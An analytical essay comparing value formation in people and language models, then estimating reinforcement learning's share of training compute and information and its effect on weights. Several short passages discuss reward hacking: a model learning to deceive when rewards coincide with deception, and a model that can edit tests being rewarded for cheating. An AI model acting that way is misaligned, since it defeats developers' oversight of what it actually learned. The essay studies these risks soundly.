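People, too, can get better at predicting others without becoming more like them. A con artist, for example, has to know what honest people expect and what they will say when they grow suspicious. The argument Pope made to Filan (2023), based on the similar proportions of prediction and reward in people and models, works only if learning to predict people's behaviour also gives the learner some of their values.

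### Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice hears Bob say something odd in a certain situation. A language model pretrained on the same remark would become more likely to write it in that situation, but Alice doesn't necessarily become more likely to say it. In Byrnes's version of the example, she might just ask Bob what he is talking about. She can still now imagine what Bob would say next time, which Byrnes agrees is useful. But he thinks a device in her brain that made her repeat Bob's remarks by reflex would hinder her learning.

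*Foom & Doom 2* gives the mechanical reason for the difference. When Alice predicts Bob, her brain predicts sounds and images. When she speaks, it sends commands to the muscles of her mouth, and there is no simple way to turn those predictions into commands. In a language model, both the prediction and the action are a choice of token. The gap between prediction and action can be wide in other animals too. Female zebra finches, for example, memorise a song they never sing.

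Byrnes thinks people's wish to imitate others always comes from reward in the end, even if they aren't aware of it. Someone is more likely to try skateboarding if their hero takes it up and less likely if an enemy does, even though they could be equally good at predicting what the skateboarder does in either case.

Knowing what other people want doesn't by itself make someone share their values. Byrnes imagines watching a man called Ahmed queue up and get an ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wanted and how to get it, but this gives her a reason to join the queue only if she already likes ice cream. Hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets are thinking, without sharing their goals. Most people would also feel something about Ahmed, such as pity or mild contempt, and Byrnes attributes that to innate social drives.

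He makes a related objection to the idea that parents train their children. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, had learned Go only by playing against paid human opponents, they would have affected what it learned, but it would have learned to exploit their mistakes rather than to play as they do. A child surrounded by honest people might similarly learn how easy they are to fool. Raters in RLHF have more direct control, since they can choose the answer they want.

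Alice and the model differ less than they first seem to, because a language model also learns to represent people it does not imitate. A transcript of the conversation would contain both Bob's remark and Alice's puzzled reply, and a base model learns to write whichever comes next. After post-training, a polite assistant can predict what a rude customer would say without becoming rude to the user.

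This reply only partly answers Byrnes's objection, since a base model still needs no motive to write Bob's line. Byrnes points out that it might continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat. If developers connect the model to tools, a continuation like that can become an action, so something resembling a goal has passed from human text into behaviour without any reward. But human text also includes the words of liars, and pretraining teaches a model to continue both those and the words of honest people. The model favours one over the other only to the extent that the context makes it more likely.

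### Innate social rewards

Honesty is a good test case for what prediction doesn't explain about people. Suppose the child who said "damn" is now six. She breaks a plate while alone in the kitchen and could easily blame the dog, but she tells her father the truth even though she expects a scolding. Prediction can explain how she knows what counts as a lie and what her father will say, but it doesn't obviously explain why she cares about being honest.

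Byrnes's explanation divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is hardwired and supplies the rewards. It has some simple senses of its own, including a visual area in the midbrain that can detect faces and sudden movement before the cortex has learned what a face is. But the steering subsystem has no concept of honesty, and evolution could not have specified in advance which neurons in this girl's cortex would come to represent it.

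Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors connect the two systems. According to Asterisk, each assessor learns to predict one reaction of the steering subsystem from whatever the learning subsystem is representing. Suppose the girl once owned up to spilling milk, and her grandmother smiled and hugged her. The steering subsystem can react to a smile and a hug without any information about the reason for them. An assessor learns to predict that reaction from the girl's thoughts at the time, which include the kitchen and the idea of owning up. Over many occasions, the kitchen predicts the reaction poorly, so its connections to the assessor weaken, while those from "owning up" survive. Eventually the thought of owning up is enough for the assessor to predict a pleasant reaction, and the steering subsystem can use that prediction when setting the reward. So even Byrnes's account of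 motivation involves prediction, though the assessors predict innate reactions.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes develops the account further and divides the social rewards into four streams called sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. Approval matters most for honesty. It feels good when a friend, or someone the girl admires, thinks well of her, and bad when they think badly of her. Byrnes believes that imagining their reaction gives a weaker version of the same reward, and that people do this perhaps 10,000 times a day. This would explain the girl's honesty in the empty kitchen, because she can picture her grandmother's approval with nobody there, and after enough repetition honesty itself seems good to her. Byrnes describes his own sense of integrity in much the same way. He says it began with social drives, and that he now feels some pull towards acting with integrity even when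 he is certain nobody would catch him.

On this account, the values the girl develops depend on whom she admires. Byrnes notes that thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore or openly defy the norms of forty-year-olds. If the girl's heroes were swindlers, she might take pride in a convincing lie about the dog.

It is harder to explain through approval why she would also scold her brother for lying. Scolding him wins approval only if other people already take it as a sign that she values honesty, and something must have started that pattern. Byrnes suggests that people first got angry with anyone who made their own lives worse. Once others had learned to read anger as disapproval, showing anger at a liar became a way to please people who dislike lying. He admits that he hasn't worked out the first step in detail.

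The biological evidence is suggestive at best. Asterisk cites research from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company. It also cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had built many specialised functions there. Neither finding shows that people have an innate reward for approval, or that such a reward produces honesty.

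Psychopaths might offer a more direct test, because some of them seem to predict other people well without caring about them. Byrnes says psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care ended up teaching them to fake empathy. If that is right, growing up among people who talk about kindness and honesty isn't enough to make someone value either. But Byrnes makes this claim in passing and gives no figures. Psychopaths may also differ from other people in more than their social rewards.

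### Values that reward builds in context

Shard theory also treats reward as decisive, but it assumes much simpler innate machinery. Pope and Turner describe the brain's reward circuitry as crude. They attribute the complexity of human values to what a person happened to be thinking and doing when rewards arrived, and to the model of the world she had learned by prediction.

*Shard Theory* begins with the example of a baby and a red lollipop. At first the baby responds only to a bright red disk in the middle of its view. If it reaches out and tastes sugar, reward strengthens the computation that was active just before, making it more likely to run the next time such a disk appears. If crying happens to bring the lollipop closer, reward strengthens the computation behind the crying too, and the two computations become linked. A shard is a computation that reward has strengthened in this way.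 As the baby's model of the world improves, its shards can respond to things out of sight and help choose among plans.

The girl in the kitchen has at least two relevant shards. One formed when she owned up to spilling the milk and her grandmother hugged her, and it inclines her to tell her father. Another formed around past scoldings and inclines her to blame the dog. Pope and Turner describe such shards as bidding for and against plans, and here the first outbids the second. The hug strengthened a way of thinking that the broken plate now triggers, so she doesn't need to expect another hug to own up again.

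This account fits the way people are honest in some settings and not in others better than a single drive for approval might. The girl could be honest with her grandmother and still lie to her brother, because reward built the habit in one setting and not in the other. It is less clear how her honesty would spread to situations where it has never been rewarded. Under shard theory, the explanation has to be that her world model treats the new situation as similar to the old ones, so the result depends a good deal on what she has learned by prediction.

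Shard theorists and Byrnes agree that genes can't locate a learned concept such as honesty in the brain, but they disagree about how much genes can do despite this. Shard theorists call the brain's reward function crude, while Byrnes guesses that it would take tens of thousands of lines of code. Even political attitudes are partly heritable, although no gene could contain the idea of a political party, and this is awkward for shard theory. Shard theorists could answer that genes affect how different parts of the brain learn, which is presumably how genes affect mathematical ability without encoding any mathematics.

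### Values as concepts learned from language

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, gives prediction a much larger role. In Millidge's view, human values are mostly concepts that the cortex learns from language and culture, much as a language model does. A child hears people call things honest, fair or selfish, and has to grasp these concepts to predict what people will say and do. The concepts then take on positive or negative value, partly through reward and partly through their associations with other concepts.

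A greatly simplified example shows how association could work. Suppose the brain gives each concept a position, written as two numbers, and uses the first number as its estimate of the concept's value. "Good" is at (1, 0), so its value is 1. "Owning up" starts at (0.1, 0.9), so its value is 0.1. The girl then hears many stories in which brave and good children own up. Concepts that occur in similar contexts end up close together, so "owning up" moves closer to "good", to (0.6, 0.7), and its value rises to 0.6. Predictive learning has made her value honesty more, although nobody has ever rewarded her for it.

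Millidge thinks the same mechanism makes propaganda work and explains why people hold clusters of political opinions with no logical connection. If someone already likes one opinion and keeps hearing it together with another, some of the liking carries over to the second.

The concept must then affect what the girl does. Millidge points out that people in rich countries can usually meet their basic needs, so hunger and danger don't determine most of their choices. Instead, they ask what they *should* do, and their culture has largely taught them the answer. The prefrontal cortex can use the learned world model to produce a plan that fits "what I should do", and Millidge believes it can sometimes do this without the reward system. The girl would own up because that is what a good person does in the stories she knows.

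This suggests a partial answer to the Alice example. In Millidge's account, the motor cortex learns to turn an intended state, such as holding a cup, into the movements that bring it about, by comparing that state with the sensory feedback that follows. Alice's prediction of Bob's next remark isn't an intention of hers, so it produces no movement, but a prediction of what she would say if she were being honest could serve as an intention. Byrnes would presumably reply that reward determines which imagined version of herself she acts on.

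Byrnes and Millidge have discussed their disagreement directly, and it is narrower than it first appears. Byrnes objected that wanting to impress one's friends is as basic as wanting food, so a well-fed person is still responding to innate drives. Millidge accepted that status is innately rewarding, but thinks learned values shape how people pursue it. Byrnes also doubted that words matter so much, since some people have trouble putting their values into words. Millidge replied that he meant "linguistic" to cover abstract concepts generally.

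Millidge's account also depends on reward at several points. Parents and friends usually praise children who act on the right values, and Millidge includes this praise when explaining how a concept comes to motivate anyone. In the two-number example, something had to make the first number count as value, and it was probably earlier reward. Prediction supplies the concept of honesty and its place among other concepts, but without some reward, someone might understand honesty perfectly and be indifferent to it.

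All three accounts can explain why the girl tells her father about the broken plate, so the example doesn't favor any of them. Their predictions would differ for a child who had often heard honesty praised but had almost never been praised for it herself. Millidge would expect her to value it anyway. Shard theory predicts that she would value it much less, unless rewards for something similar had carried over. On Byrnes's account, it would depend on whether she admired the people giving the praise. Ordinary childhoods rarely test these predictions, because parents who talk about honesty tend to reward it too.

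### Copying without an obvious reward

People seem to copy a good deal from others without any observable reward. A child who moves to another town may pick up the local accent and her new friends' gestures, though nobody has praised her for either. Norms such as honesty may spread in a similar way. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a proposed set of psychological mechanisms that lead people to learn the rules around them, follow those rules and punish others who break them. These mechanisms seem to work largely without deliberate reasoning.

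An automatic process can still involve reward. Dopamine guides a young songbird's copying, although someone watching it practise would see no reward either. For norms, the reward may often be visible. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and that theorists of cultural evolution have said little about this. Disapproval may be as slight as a raised eyebrow, so the child with the new accent could have received plenty of it without anyone noticing.

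Byrnes's position risks becoming impossible to test if any copied gesture counts as evidence of a hidden reward. His better evidence is that people copy selectively, as in the example of the hero and the enemy on skateboards. But people probably watch those they admire more closely and so learn to predict them better, which could also explain the selective copying. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give people equal exposure to a person they liked and a person they disliked, and then see whom they copied.

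Reward might also start the copying without being needed to maintain it. If people have something like the action prediction error found in mice, the girl might need a motive to try out her friends' accent but then keep it through repetition alone.

An inborn system for learning norms would be evidence against Byrnes's claim that all imitation comes from reward. It would do less to support the comparison with language models, because the system would have evolved specifically to learn norms, while next-token training includes nothing designed to distinguish norms from other regularities in the text.

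### Consequences for the comparison with language models

If Byrnes is right, prediction and reinforcement have different functions in a child and a language model, even if their proportions are similar. Both might get 99 per cent of their information from prediction, but this would shape how the model acts, whereas the child would learn what other people are like and her innate rewards would determine how she responds. Premise 4 of the argument from similar training, that each kind of learning has the same function in both, would then be false. The fact that most people turn out decent would be evidence about human social drives, but only weak evidence about how a large share of prediction affects a model's values.

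Byrnes's objection removes one reason for optimism about language models, but it doesn't mean they must turn out worse than people. He still thinks pretraining is comparatively safe because it copies human behaviour so directly, and he expects ruthlessness from systems that get their abilities from reinforcement.

Shard theory preserves more of the comparison between brains and language models. In both, prediction would supply the concepts and reward would build some of them into values. But which values formed would depend on what the learner was thinking when each reward arrived, which can't be inferred from the proportion of reward to prediction. A model might get very few rewards and still learn to deceive if they came when it was deceiving someone.

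Millidge's account is the most favourable to Pope's argument, because both people and models would learn their values through prediction. Millidge expects a system trained on human text to form much the same value concepts as people, and larger systems to do this better. Such a system might have an advantage over people, since it would learn the values they profess without hunger and the other drives that lead them to act against those values.

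Early versions of ChatGPT provide some evidence that value spreads between related concepts in a model too. Millidge reports that ChatGPT would write an inspiring song about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump, and doubts that human raters had ever scored songs about either. Millidge thinks it more likely that training had attached approval to a broad political direction, which the model then applied to songs. OpenAI has not published the ratings, so this explanation is a guess.

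Having the right concept doesn't guarantee that reward will attach to it. The girl may have owned up only after an adult had seen the damage, and been hugged each time. Her brain could then link the hugs to honesty, or to confessing after being caught. Only the link to honesty would lead her to tell her father about the plate. Millidge regards the same ambiguity as a central unsolved problem in training language models, because a reward for an honest answer doesn't show which feature of the answer earned it.

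## How much compute and information reinforcement contributes

Rewards such as a hug for a child or a passed test for a language model give the learner very little information about what it did right. But developers now use a great deal of computation to generate and score a model's attempts. Reinforcement can therefore account for a much larger share of the computation in training than of the information. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, it accounts for about 5 per cent of the computation and, on a rough calculation, less than one part in a million of the information.

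### What developers have disclosed

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) used to train the model underlying DeepSeek's R1. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU-hours, and extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000. All post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement, took 5,000, or about 0.2 per cent of the total.

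*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 GPUs ran for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason by reinforcement alone, and for roughly 80 hours to train R1. The two runs used about 142,000 GPU-hours, and creating example answers for fine-tuning used 5,000 more. The total is 5.5 per cent of the GPU-hours used to pretrain V3. R1's run alone is only 1.5 per cent, and that figure may include some fine-tuning.

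OpenAI (2025) reported using "an additional order of magnitude" of training compute for its reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, but gave no absolute figure and no comparison with pretraining. *How far can reasoning models scale?*, from the research group Epoch AI, argues that the increase must refer to reinforcement. In OpenAI's chart, an early version of o3's predecessor, o1, scored about 25 per cent on a hard mathematics competition with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that were all the compute used to train it, the model could hardly have scored so high.

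In July 2025, xAI announced in *Grok 4* that it had run reinforcement "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Stephanie Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI said this was ten times the reinforcement compute of Grok 3. The written announcement gives no figures for how compute was split between pretraining and reinforcement, but a chart in the launch video showed both. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, takes that chart to suggest that the two had become equal.

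Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has gone further. In February 2026, its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reported 20 times as much reinforcement as for the previous version, on the same pretrained model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining that base model had. This comparison includes all post-training, so reinforcement alone may not have exceeded pretraining. *Composer*, the product page for the version released in May 2026, attributes 85 per cent of the model's compute to "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Some of that was prediction, since *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes continued pretraining as part of the work. Cursor also has less reason to spend on pretraining than OpenAI or Google, because it specialises in coding and starts from another company's base model.

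### Estimates from outside the companies

Most other figures are guesses, some better informed than others. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, AJ Kourabi and Patel (2026) estimated post-training at Alibaba's Qwen team and at Google. Epoch AI made its estimates in May 2025.

| Model | Compute relative to pretraining | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 20% (reinforcement) | Epoch AI |
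| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% (reinforcement) | Epoch AI |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% (reinforcement) | Epoch AI |
| Qwen's models | about 5% (all post-training) | Kourabi and Patel |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch | probably under 5% (all post-training) | Kourabi and Patel |

The figures for Nvidia and Microsoft are low partly because other companies had already done much of the reinforcement. Phi-4-reasoning made only about 46,000 attempts at problems during its own reinforcement stage, but Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Nvidia similarly used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Training on another model's reasoning is imitation, but Byrnes would count it as reinforcement because reward shaped the text being copied.

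Ord guessed in October 2025 that reinforcement at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not quite match pretraining yet, but was probably close. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless Google increased its reinforcement very quickly. Kourabi and Patel say that Google did spend more on post-training for Gemini 3, though still little compared with other labs.

In July 2026 Byrnes cited a guess that reinforcement with verifiable rewards takes 20 per cent of training compute, and added that for all he knew the share could be above 50 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is weakly sourced, because a reader of his essay got it from a chatbot, which based it on public models and hints about private ones. Byrnes had originally written that he vaguely recalled a figure above 50 per cent, but he changed the passage when he couldn't find that figure's source.

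Reinforcement's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or in arithmetic performed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement only 5 to 20 per cent, and their appendix uses an even lower range for reinforcement. Much of reinforcement is generating text one token at a time, which leaves chips idle while data moves to and from memory. If pretraining runs at 30 per cent of peak speed and reinforcement at 10, a reinforcement stage that takes half the GPU-hours performs only a quarter of the arithmetic.

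The 20 per cent figure for DeepSeek-R1 looks far too high. Epoch AI assumes 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in its estimate. Each chip would have had to run about 18 per cent faster than its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic to do that many in the 142,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports. At a more ordinary 10 per cent of peak speed, those hours give about 5 × 10²² operations, or 1.7 per cent of V3's pretraining. Faster 8-bit arithmetic would raise this share somewhat, but not to anywhere near 20 per cent.

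All these shares are for final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models OpenAI never released, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it involved reinforcement.

### Why developers pay for it

A developer who allocates compute sensibly will add reinforcement until another GPU-hour helps about as much there as in pretraining. A high share of compute for reinforcement therefore shows that the last of it was worth adding, but we can infer little from it about how much of the finished model's ability came from reinforcement. Pretraining may have supplied most of that ability early on and then reached diminishing returns. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that ten times as much pretraining compute removes only about 11 per cent of the loss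 that training can still remove.

Reinforcement has diminishing returns as well. From OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, Ord estimates that raising a mathematics score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement, whereas letting the model think 100 times as long achieves the same. Ord concluded that the gains available for little compute would end once reinforcement used as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data are limited and that reinforcement has probably become more efficient since those models. Cursor's Composer 1.5 also gives some reason to doubt Ord's conclusion, since it kept improving after its reinforcement compute exceeded its pretraining compute, most of all on difficult tasks.

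### Bits per token

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how many bits a model can learn from each token during pretraining. At the start, the maximum is about 16 bits, which is how many it takes to identify one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 if all are equally likely. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the maximum falls to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from context, and about 3 bits per token remain.

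In reinforcement on a task with a pass-or-fail result, the model generates the whole attempt before it receives at most one bit. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per competition mathematics problem, and a later version used about 23,000, so the model gets less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Agents that work for hours need far more tokens. The evaluation group METR allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including those it read, in tests of software tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of them, in which case it would get at most one bit for roughly a million tokens written.

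The gap is then a factor of about 30,000 for the mathematics problems and 3 million for the long tasks. Ord summarizes that the new kind of training provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour, a range that allows for much uncertainty.

DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate for one model. At 3 bits per token, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining contained about 44 trillion bits. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 assumed 2 trillion generated tokens, but scaling that down to fit the reported GPU-hours gives about 170 billion. If each attempt ran to 10,000 tokens, there were about 17 million attempts. At no more than one bit per attempt, they supplied at most 17 million bits, or about 0.00004 per cent of the pretraining total. Shorter attempts early in training would make this share several times larger, but it would still be tiny.

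Ord stresses that these are ceilings, and a model may learn much less. Pretraining can fall especially far short of its ceiling because some of the surprise in text is noise. A document listing the results of fair coin tosses would supply one bit per toss, but no model would get better at predicting the next toss. The ceiling for reinforcement is higher when the score reflects partial success, because such a score carries more than one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

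### Information and the pass rate

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out that Ord's comparison covers only half of the problem. The information per unit of compute is the number of samples per unit of compute multiplied by the information in each sample. Long attempts reduce the first factor. The second depends on the pass rate p, the probability that the model gives the correct answer. A label, which states the correct answer outright, supplies

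−log₂ p bits

and a pass-or-fail reward supplies, on average,

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The second expression is called the binary entropy of p. It is largest at p = 0.5, where the result is hardest to guess.

| Pass rate | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

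An untrained model that picks one token out of 100,000 at random corresponds to the top row. Almost every guess is wrong, and each wrong guess teaches it almost nothing. It would need about 300,000 guesses to have a 95 per cent chance of picking the right token at least once, whereas a label would give it the answer immediately. This is why developers don't use reward to teach a model language from scratch.

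The bottom row looks wrong, because someone who knows the right answer also knows whether a guess was right, so a reward can't supply more than a label. Several readers objected that the two formulas measure different things. The reward's value is an average over success and failure, but the label's value is only for the case in which the correct answer was the one with probability p. A fair comparison averages the label over every possible answer:

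average information from a label = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability the model gives to answer i. Take the four words that could follow "So long and thanks for", with probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. If these are the only possibilities and the probabilities are accurate, a label supplies 1.75 bits on average. If the model instead picks a word according to those probabilities and learns only whether it was right, it gets 0.86.

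The correction leaves the top row unchanged and makes the label compare better with the reward in the lower rows. At a pass rate of one half, the label provides only one bit if there is only one wrong answer, but about 6 bits if the other half of the probability is spread evenly over 1,000 wrong answers. The label and the reward provide equal information only when there are two possible answers, as in the Brocanto2 grammar lessons.

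Dwarkesh Patel also argues that reinforcement would spend most of its time near the top of the table, assuming that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same compute. Readers disputed this too. The regularities researchers have found may concern the error rate, in which case raising the pass rate from 90 to 99 per cent could take as much compute as reaching 90 per cent. The dispute matters less in practice than in theory, because pretraining has usually brought a language model's pass rate well above zero before reinforcement starts.

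Developers can keep the pass rate near 50 per cent by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. During reinforcement, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, and Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run went on. At a pass rate of 95 per cent, each result provides 0.29 bits, so moving to tasks the model solves half the time more than triples the information per result.

Cursor also added a second source of information. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist hardly affects the final reward. For such mistakes, Cursor inserted a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changed the probabilities the model gave to its next tokens, and Cursor trained the model to produce those new probabilities without the hint. The hints supply much more than one bit per attempt, and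 the model learns from them by imitation, though a developer might record all of this training as reinforcement.

### Byrnes's inference and Millidge's reply

Drawing on both arguments, Byrnes reckons that reinforcement might supply only 0.01 per cent of a model's information even if it took half of the training compute. In that case reinforcement and prediction would use equal compute, and Ord estimates that reinforcement then supplies less than a ten-thousandth as much information as prediction. With a fifth of the compute, reinforcement would supply about 0.0025 per cent. For tasks that take a million tokens, the share would be far smaller still.

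He suggests that the changes to the weights might be in the same proportion unless the learning rates differ greatly, but this doesn't follow from the number of bits. The policy gradient applies each reward to every token in the attempt, so a single bit can change many weights.

Byrnes first said his argument showed that an hour of reinforcement contributes far less to a model's *capabilities*. A reader asked why companies would then use a fifth or more of their compute on it. Byrnes changed the wording to say that reinforcement conveys far less *information*, and explained that a small change to a model can still make it much better at the things companies care about. The narrower claim is easier to defend but somewhat less interesting.

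Two days later, Beren Millidge published what amounts to a reply. Millidge found the information argument convincing and was puzzled that reinforcement works so well in practice. A model that can barely do a task may do it almost perfectly after a few hundred or a few thousand steps of reinforcement. Gains sometimes appear within ten steps, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing.

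Millidge answers that pretraining and reinforcement supply information about different things. Pretraining supplies an enormous number of bits, but nearly all of them help the model predict particular tokens, most of which have no bearing on whether it completes a task. The single bit from a reward indicates whether the model completed the task. In signal-processing terms, reinforcement supplies little information but has a high signal-to-noise ratio.

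At *K2-Horizon*'s final pretraining loss, 30,000 tokens of ordinary text, the length of one of its attempts at an office task, contain about 42,000 bits. If one bit in 100,000 concerned how to complete office tasks, the text would supply 0.42 relevant bits, while an attempt with an even chance of success supplies 1 bit. If one in 1,000 did, the text would supply 42 relevant bits, far more than the attempt. Nobody has measured the real proportion, and it must vary with the task.

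As evidence, Millidge observes that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement, although the fine-tuning loss gives a correction at every token. But a model learns little about the world from text it wrote itself, apart from the fact that the attempt succeeded, so both methods depend largely on the same information. Reinforcement also makes failed attempts less likely, which fine-tuning on successes does not do, and this could explain much of its advantage.

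Millidge doesn't dispute that reinforcement provides few bits. A model can learn from a few bits to do reliably what it already does sometimes, but it can't learn English from them. Developers therefore use mid-training to show a model examples of agents at work before they start rewarding it. The gains are also uneven, because the signal is strong on the rewarded tasks and absent elsewhere. Ord had already reached a similar view through a different argument. He expects models to improve greatly on the tasks their developers reward, but to gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with each larger round of pretraining.

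### Influence on behaviour

The number of bits limits how much detail rewards can specify, but a model's values may not need much detail. The 17 million bits estimated for R1 amount to about two megabytes, roughly the plain text of four novels. Someone could describe a goal, or a complete code of conduct, in much less. Another of Byrnes's readers made this point by noting that a working reinforcement learning program fits into 500 lines of code. A model's goals and habits of reasoning might need similarly little information, while its knowledge of what each bakery in Norway sells takes up a great deal but hardly affects its safety. Byrnes agreed in part, but replied that pretraining supplies goal-like behaviour as well as facts.

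Reinforcement's small share of the information is therefore weak evidence that it has not changed a model's values, especially if rewards only have to select a character that the model can already imitate. The limit on information from rewards is stronger evidence that reinforcement has not created elaborate dispositions that appear nowhere in the text, since rewards would have to build those up bit by bit. Even then, the limit doesn't cover information from other sources, such as the web pages and error messages that an agent reads during its attempts. Reward can select whichever responses to that information score well.

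Reinforcement could use half of a model's training compute and leave its behaviour almost unchanged if the model fails every attempt at each problem or passes every attempt. All the rewards for a problem then equal their average, so the basic policy gradient makes no change. But more compute allows more attempts, which makes training more likely to find and reinforce a rare reward hack.

Reinforcement's share of training compute is no longer small at xAI, if Ord has read the chart correctly, and probably not at Cursor either. But pretraining still contributes far more information than reinforcement does. Someone who thinks a high proportion of prediction in training protects a model's values would have to say whether they mean compute or information, and why that measure should matter.

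Neither the amount of compute nor the amount of information depends on what the reward is given for. Millidge sets this question aside by assuming that the reward captures exactly what the developers want. Two developers could train the same base model to fix bugs with the same number of GPU-hours and the same pass rate, but only the one who lets the model edit the tests would risk rewarding it for cheating.

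## What reinforcement changes in a model's weights and abilities

Most comparisons of a model before and after reinforcement find modest changes in its weights and a large gain in reliability. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement also gives a model new abilities, partly because they disagree about what counts as having an ability.

### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten published models with their versions before reinforcement. Reinforcement left between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 per cent of the weights were unchanged even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement.

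The weights that changed seem to account for nearly all of the effect. The researchers repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen and got almost the same models, which did at least as well on the tests. One of these models scored 72.2 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8 per cent for the model from the ordinary run.

Some of this stability comes from rounding. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.008, so a weight that should move from 1 to 1.003 stays at 1. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by 0.00001 or less, although bfloat16 can store smaller changes than that in very small weights.

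In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted a weight as unchanged if any change fell within a tolerance that depends on the weight's size. By this measure, reinforcement left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. Raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent stability under reinforcement. In their fairest comparison, they trained the same 14-billion-weight model separately with each method until the two versions were about equally good at mathematics. Reinforcement left 68.3 per cent of the weights unchanged, and fine-tuning left 18.8 per cent.

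However, these counts don't isolate the effect of reward. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, which is filtered imitation, 91.2 per cent of the weights stayed the same, compared with only about 7 per cent when a model learned by DPO from answers unlike its own. The weights seem to change little mainly when the training text resembles what the model would have written already. Six of the ten "reinforcement" models had learned from fixed sets of answers, by DPO or a similar method, rather than from fresh rollouts.

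### How far the main directions turn

A weight matrix amplifies some patterns in its input much more than others, and its main directions are the patterns it amplifies most. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement turned these directions only slightly and hardly changed the amount of amplification. Supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post, estimates from the paper's plots that the directions rotated about 5 degrees under reinforcement and 50 under fine-tuning. The 5-degree estimate is close to the 1.6 to 3.8 degrees in *K2-Horizon*.

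Zhu and colleagues think the structure from pretraining steers reinforcement away from the main directions. To test this, they rearranged the weights in two layers of a model without changing what the model computed. In those layers, reinforcement then changed a different set of weights, which overlapped with the original set no more than expected by chance. In the untouched layers, it changed much the same weights as before. So pretraining helps determine which weights reinforcement changes, as well as what the model can do before reinforcement.

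The comparison of angles has some of the same weaknesses as the counts. Fine-tuning usually trained the model on another model's reasoning, while reinforcement trained it on its own. Neither paper measures how far pretraining had moved the weights from their random starting values, so their results don't show what share of the total change came from reinforcement.

### Why a small change in weights can have a large effect

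A model uses the same weights for every token it writes, so a small change can affect an answer thousands of times. Suppose a model writes "wait" and rechecks its work after 10 per cent of doubtful steps. If training raises the raw score of "wait" by 2, the probability rises to about 45 per cent. The model will then catch many more of its mistakes without having learned any new mathematics.

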